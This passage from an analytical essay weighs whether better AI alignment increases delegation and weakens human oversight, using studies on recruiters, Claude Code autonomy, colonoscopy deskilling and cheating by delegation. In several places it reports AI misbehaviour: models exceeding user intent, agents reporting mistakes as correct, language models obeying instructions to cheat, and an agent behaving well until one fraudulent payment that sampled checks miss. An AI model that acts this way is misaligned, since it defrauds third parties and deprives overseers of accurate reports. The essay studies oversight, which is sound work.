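Better alignment also becomes more valuable as capability rises. Suppose an agent has the skill for 2.5% of projects but spoils a tenth of those by doing something the client had forbidden. Fixing that fault would yield one more usable project in every 400. If the agent had the skill for 41%, the same fix would yield about 16 more. An alignment breakthrough in 2025 might therefore have added very little delegation, while the same breakthrough in late 2026 could add a lot. If so, judging from past experience would lead us to underestimate the effect that Critch fears.

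More capable models can do more damage, so developers may demand better alignment before releasing them. OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of alignment partly because of what GPT-6.1 Astra could do to other people's computers. A fault that was tolerable in GPT-5.6 might have been intolerable in Astra just because Astra could do more damage. As models become more capable, poor alignment may hold back more releases even if alignment isn't getting worse.

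### Slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give another explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, a more capable or better-aligned model will not transform a firm's work as soon as it comes out.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already given some evidence for this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They compare AI to electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings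 around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Electric motors worked as their owners intended from the start, so distrust can't explain that delay.

They also point out that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. In the invoice example, the clerk may know that one supplier always sends a corrected bill a week later. An agent that wanted only to help the firm would still pay the wrong bill until somebody told it about the corrections. Each firm has to find and pass on such knowledge itself, and better alignment would shorten that process only a little, perhaps by making the agent more likely to ask.

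But how quickly firms can reorganise depends partly on how reliable the agents are. The changes firms have to make before they can use agents include setting up tests, limits and approvals for when the agents go wrong. An agent that needed fewer of these would be quicker to install. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the beginning, and if they do well, older competitors may not have 40 years to adapt. The shortage of ChatGPT Pro subscriptions in September 2026 suggests that at least some customers were ready to use more AI than OpenAI could supply.

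If slow organisations are the main limit on AI use, the argument over alignment progress becomes less urgent. Releasing an aligned system five years earlier might bring its widespread use forward by only one year, so legislatures would lose little time. Better alignment would still reduce the harm from whatever people did delegate. Critch's worry applies most strongly to places that need little reorganisation, such as software companies, where work already happens on computers and automated tests can catch many mistakes.

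### Separating alignment from capability

OpenAI's recent upgrades could help to separate these explanations, because alignment and capability didn't always improve together:

| Upgrade | Capability | Alignment in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | Better at cybersecurity | Went beyond the user's intent more often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Much better at cybersecurity | About half as many serious flags |
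| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Better at professional and scientific work | Similar on most tests, but left out more obstacles |

Companies that sell agents could use their records to compare how long a task customers gave an agent, which files and accounts they let it use, and how often they made it stop for approval before and after each upgrade. Alignment would look important if customers extended the agent's authority mainly after the move to GPT-6 Astra, but capability would be the better explanation if they extended it just as much after the other two upgrades.

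Price would complicate the comparison. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers may also not know how a model did in OpenAI's alignment tests, and would notice a difference only if it affected their work. GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model with clearly worse alignment, would have been the most informative case, but customers never got it.

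Firms could also record why an agent's work failed, separating false reports of success from honest mistakes. They would need to note which failures led a manager to reduce the agent's authority, since one lie might matter more to that decision than many misread figures.

Surveys could ask directly whether poor alignment keeps firms from using AI, and should include firms that tried agents and gave them up, or never tried them. A researcher might ask managers which of two agents they would let work unchecked, if each handled 5,000 invoices a month. One gets 100 wrong but flags every mistake, while the other gets 25 wrong and reports them as correct. Managers who would accept only the first are holding back because they can't trust what an agent tells them, and more skill alone wouldn't change their minds until mistakes became very rare.

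## Whether people check less as AI becomes more reliable

A firm that lets an agent work unchecked may still be able to correct it. More reliable AI would bring about the loss of control that Critch fears only if people also became worse at noticing problems or less able to do anything about them.

At the invoice firm, this could happen through a loss of attention, skill or formal authority. The clerk who reviews payments might stop looking closely, might no longer recognise a wrong invoice after a few years without practice, or might be unable to stop a payment because the firm has changed its rules. Attention can return the next morning, but skill may take months to rebuild, and authority returns only if whoever now holds it gives it up. The economists' model of delegation leaves all this out because its manager makes only one decision.

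### Recruiters and their AI advisers

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when their AI gives better advice. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

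Recruiters were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three AI advisers, and those with an adviser knew roughly how often it was right. They judged four applications without AI, then practised on eight with their adviser, learning after each one whether they had been correct. The results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for those without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

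| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The accuracy score reflects recruiters' confidence, so a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one. Recruiters with the 75% adviser scored higher than those with the 85% adviser, though the difference was borderline significant (*p* was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* was about 0.5).

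The effect on time was much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker adviser spent 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% adviser, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference therefore doesn't show that good AI made recruiters lazy. Experienced recruiters gained more than novices from the weaker adviser and less from the nearly perfect one. Dell'Acqua thinks this is because the experienced recruiters were more willing to rely on their own judgement.

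He explains the results with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and careful checking always produces one but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. With the 75% adviser, checking is worth 0.8 and following the advice 0.75, so the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. With the 85% adviser, following the advice is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of decisions wrong. The recruiter is better off, but the firm gets worse decisions. Further improvements to the adviser then reduce the mistakes.

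Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters with the 85% adviser could have been right 85% of the time by always agreeing with it, but they overruled it so often that they were right only about 74% of the time. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that another experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, partly because the recruiters read such similar descriptions of the two advisers, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

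Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results from weaker AI, because it keeps their staff alert. But a firm that followed Collins's advice would have made more accurate choices in this experiment and saved the recruiters' wages. Competition would therefore favour firms that removed their recruiters, and if every firm did so, people would have less say over who gets a job.

The experiment varied the advisers' accuracy, not their alignment. A better-aligned agent might also say when it was unsure, which would help people decide what to check. People could then check less and still catch more of the important mistakes.

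### When checking less makes sense

It may be sensible to check a system less when it is reliable. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 50 wrong and a clerk catches 90% of its mistakes, so one payment in 500 goes wrong unnoticed. If a new agent gets one in 5,000 wrong, unnoticed mistakes are ten times rarer even if nobody checks its work.

The firm could also keep checking a sample. If the clerk looks at 500 of the 5,000 payments each month and the agent starts getting one in 100 wrong, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including a mistake. But if the agent makes a single fraudulent payment, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better at finding recurring faults than at finding an agent that behaves well almost all the time and then does something terrible.

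The clerk also has to stay alert. If one payment in 5,000 is wrong, a clerk who checks 500 a month will come to a mistake about once every ten months. Missing it will usually do little harm, but the same clerk is supposed to notice when something serious happens.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Its main evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

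Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble.

That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt.

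The approval figures also don't show that experience made people more trusting. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start.

The effect of newer models is less clear. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the longest runs (the top 0.1% of turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though they shortened somewhat afterwards. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each model release, which suggests that users were also learning to trust the product, attempting harder work or benefiting from other improvements. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

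Data on Anthropic's own staff most closely match the expected pattern of people checking less as AI becomes more reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better agent gives people fewer reasons to intervene, so staff may have been watching just as closely as before.

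Other customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Yet Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable there. People are probably less involved in complex tasks partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

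Two other findings make this less alarming. Only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Claude itself classified the data, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers checked an agent's work later. The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, and people may have given agents more freedom since then.

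In its June Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that product design affects how much people delegate. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 higher than other conversations on a five-point scale of AI autonomy, and most of this gap remained (0.26) when both used the mid-sized model Sonnet. A company could therefore reduce how closely people supervise its AI by changing the interface, without improving the model's alignment.

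Over a longer period, the trend is mixed. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 reported that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But the March 2026 edition found that experienced users worked more collaboratively with Claude than newer users, according to Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might*. People may learn to hand over routine jobs and stay involved in others.

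### More output than people can read

People may also check less because agents produce too much for them to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many had begun building tools that show what the agents are doing.

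*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. This is partly reassuring, since an agent that waits for an answer is still under somebody's control. But it also means a company can get more work from its agents by letting them ask less often, and better alignment would make that easier to justify.

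*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects these findings to cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation in dangerous industries since the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Hochstein also notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the company has less reason to remove the pauses.

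If agents' output doubled again, those employees would need their whole week to read it all. They would have to rely on summaries and automatic alerts. Critch made a similar prediction, that people would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. So far the evidence comes from one AI company, which uses agents far more than most firms do.

### Skill after the AI is switched off

A hospital that stops using an AI tool needs doctors who can still work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this in endoscopists, who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some endoscopists now have AI that points out suspicious areas on the screen. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 before the centres introduced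 AI and 648 afterwards.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's summary of the results. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

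Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. That could mean they had become less skilled, or that they were looking less carefully because they were used to the AI prompting them. The difference matters because a reminder might fix the second problem within a day.

The study also can't establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody assigned colonoscopies to the two periods at random. Once AI was available, doctors may have examined different kinds of patients without it, or they may have become busier. The comparison covers only a few months around the change, so it doesn't show whether unaided detection would have recovered with practice. A fall in unaided detection also doesn't mean that patients were worse off overall, since doctors may have found more adenomas when they used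 AI.

A study by Okumura and colleagues seems to point the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the findings a "reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors might keep or even improve their skills by learning from what the AI picks out. The evidence on endoscopists is therefore too mixed to show that using AI generally makes them less skilled.

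Office workers don't report losing skills, though they may be poor judges of it. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that 68% thought they were learning more with AI. People who handed over whole tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, the sample left out people who rarely use Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people feel they are learning. The survey also didn't measure how people performed without AI, as the endoscopy study did with doctors.

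A profession can also lose skill by training fewer newcomers. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior jobs made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its agents did more work. Experienced staff can judge an agent's code today because they spent years writing their own. If other firms hire in the same way, there may eventually be fewer people who can judge that code, even if current staff keep their skills.

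### Who can still refuse

The evidence on formal authority is thinner. A Claude Code user who approves everything automatically can change the setting back, so Anthropic's figures show people relaxing their use of a permission they can still withdraw. California suspended the permits for Cruise's driverless taxis, but it had kept the legal power to do so, and San Francisco could manage without the taxis. A ministry that had dismissed the officials who used to do the work would find it much harder to take authority back from an AI. None of these experiments or usage figures covers such a case.

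Delegation to AI can also remove a less formal kind of authority, employees' ability to refuse an order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and machines respond to instructions to cheat. In one task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In another, they earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax.

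Some participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report on their behalf. Other people then played the agent and earned more if they followed the instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the task, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 obeyed about 60% to 95% of the time.

The participants didn't ask for much more cheating when they knew a machine would carry out their instructions. The die task showed no clear difference. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. The larger danger was that the machines would follow instructions to cheat that most of the human agents refused.

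How people gave their instructions seemed to matter more. In an experiment with 597 participants, 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest if they had to write explicit rules, about half if they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, and only about 15% if they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Results were similar when 801 other people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it.

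The dial probably exaggerates the effect. It had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only one as honest, so someone choosing at random would count as honest 14% of the time. A few participants may have picked a compromise without thinking of it as cheating. The stakes were also small, with at most 60 cents to win in the die task, and all four language models are now old. Newer models might refuse more or less often.

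An intent-aligned AI agent tries to cheat if its principal wants it to, whereas human agents sometimes refuse. Progress on intent alignment would therefore make refusals rarer, including those that now restrain rulers, unless developers also teach their systems when to disobey.

Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings against dishonesty, placing each either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's message. The most effective was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity would be much easier to apply to everything an agent does, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating at dice when given one. A developer who relied on specific bans instead would have to foresee each kind of dishonest order that a person might have refused.
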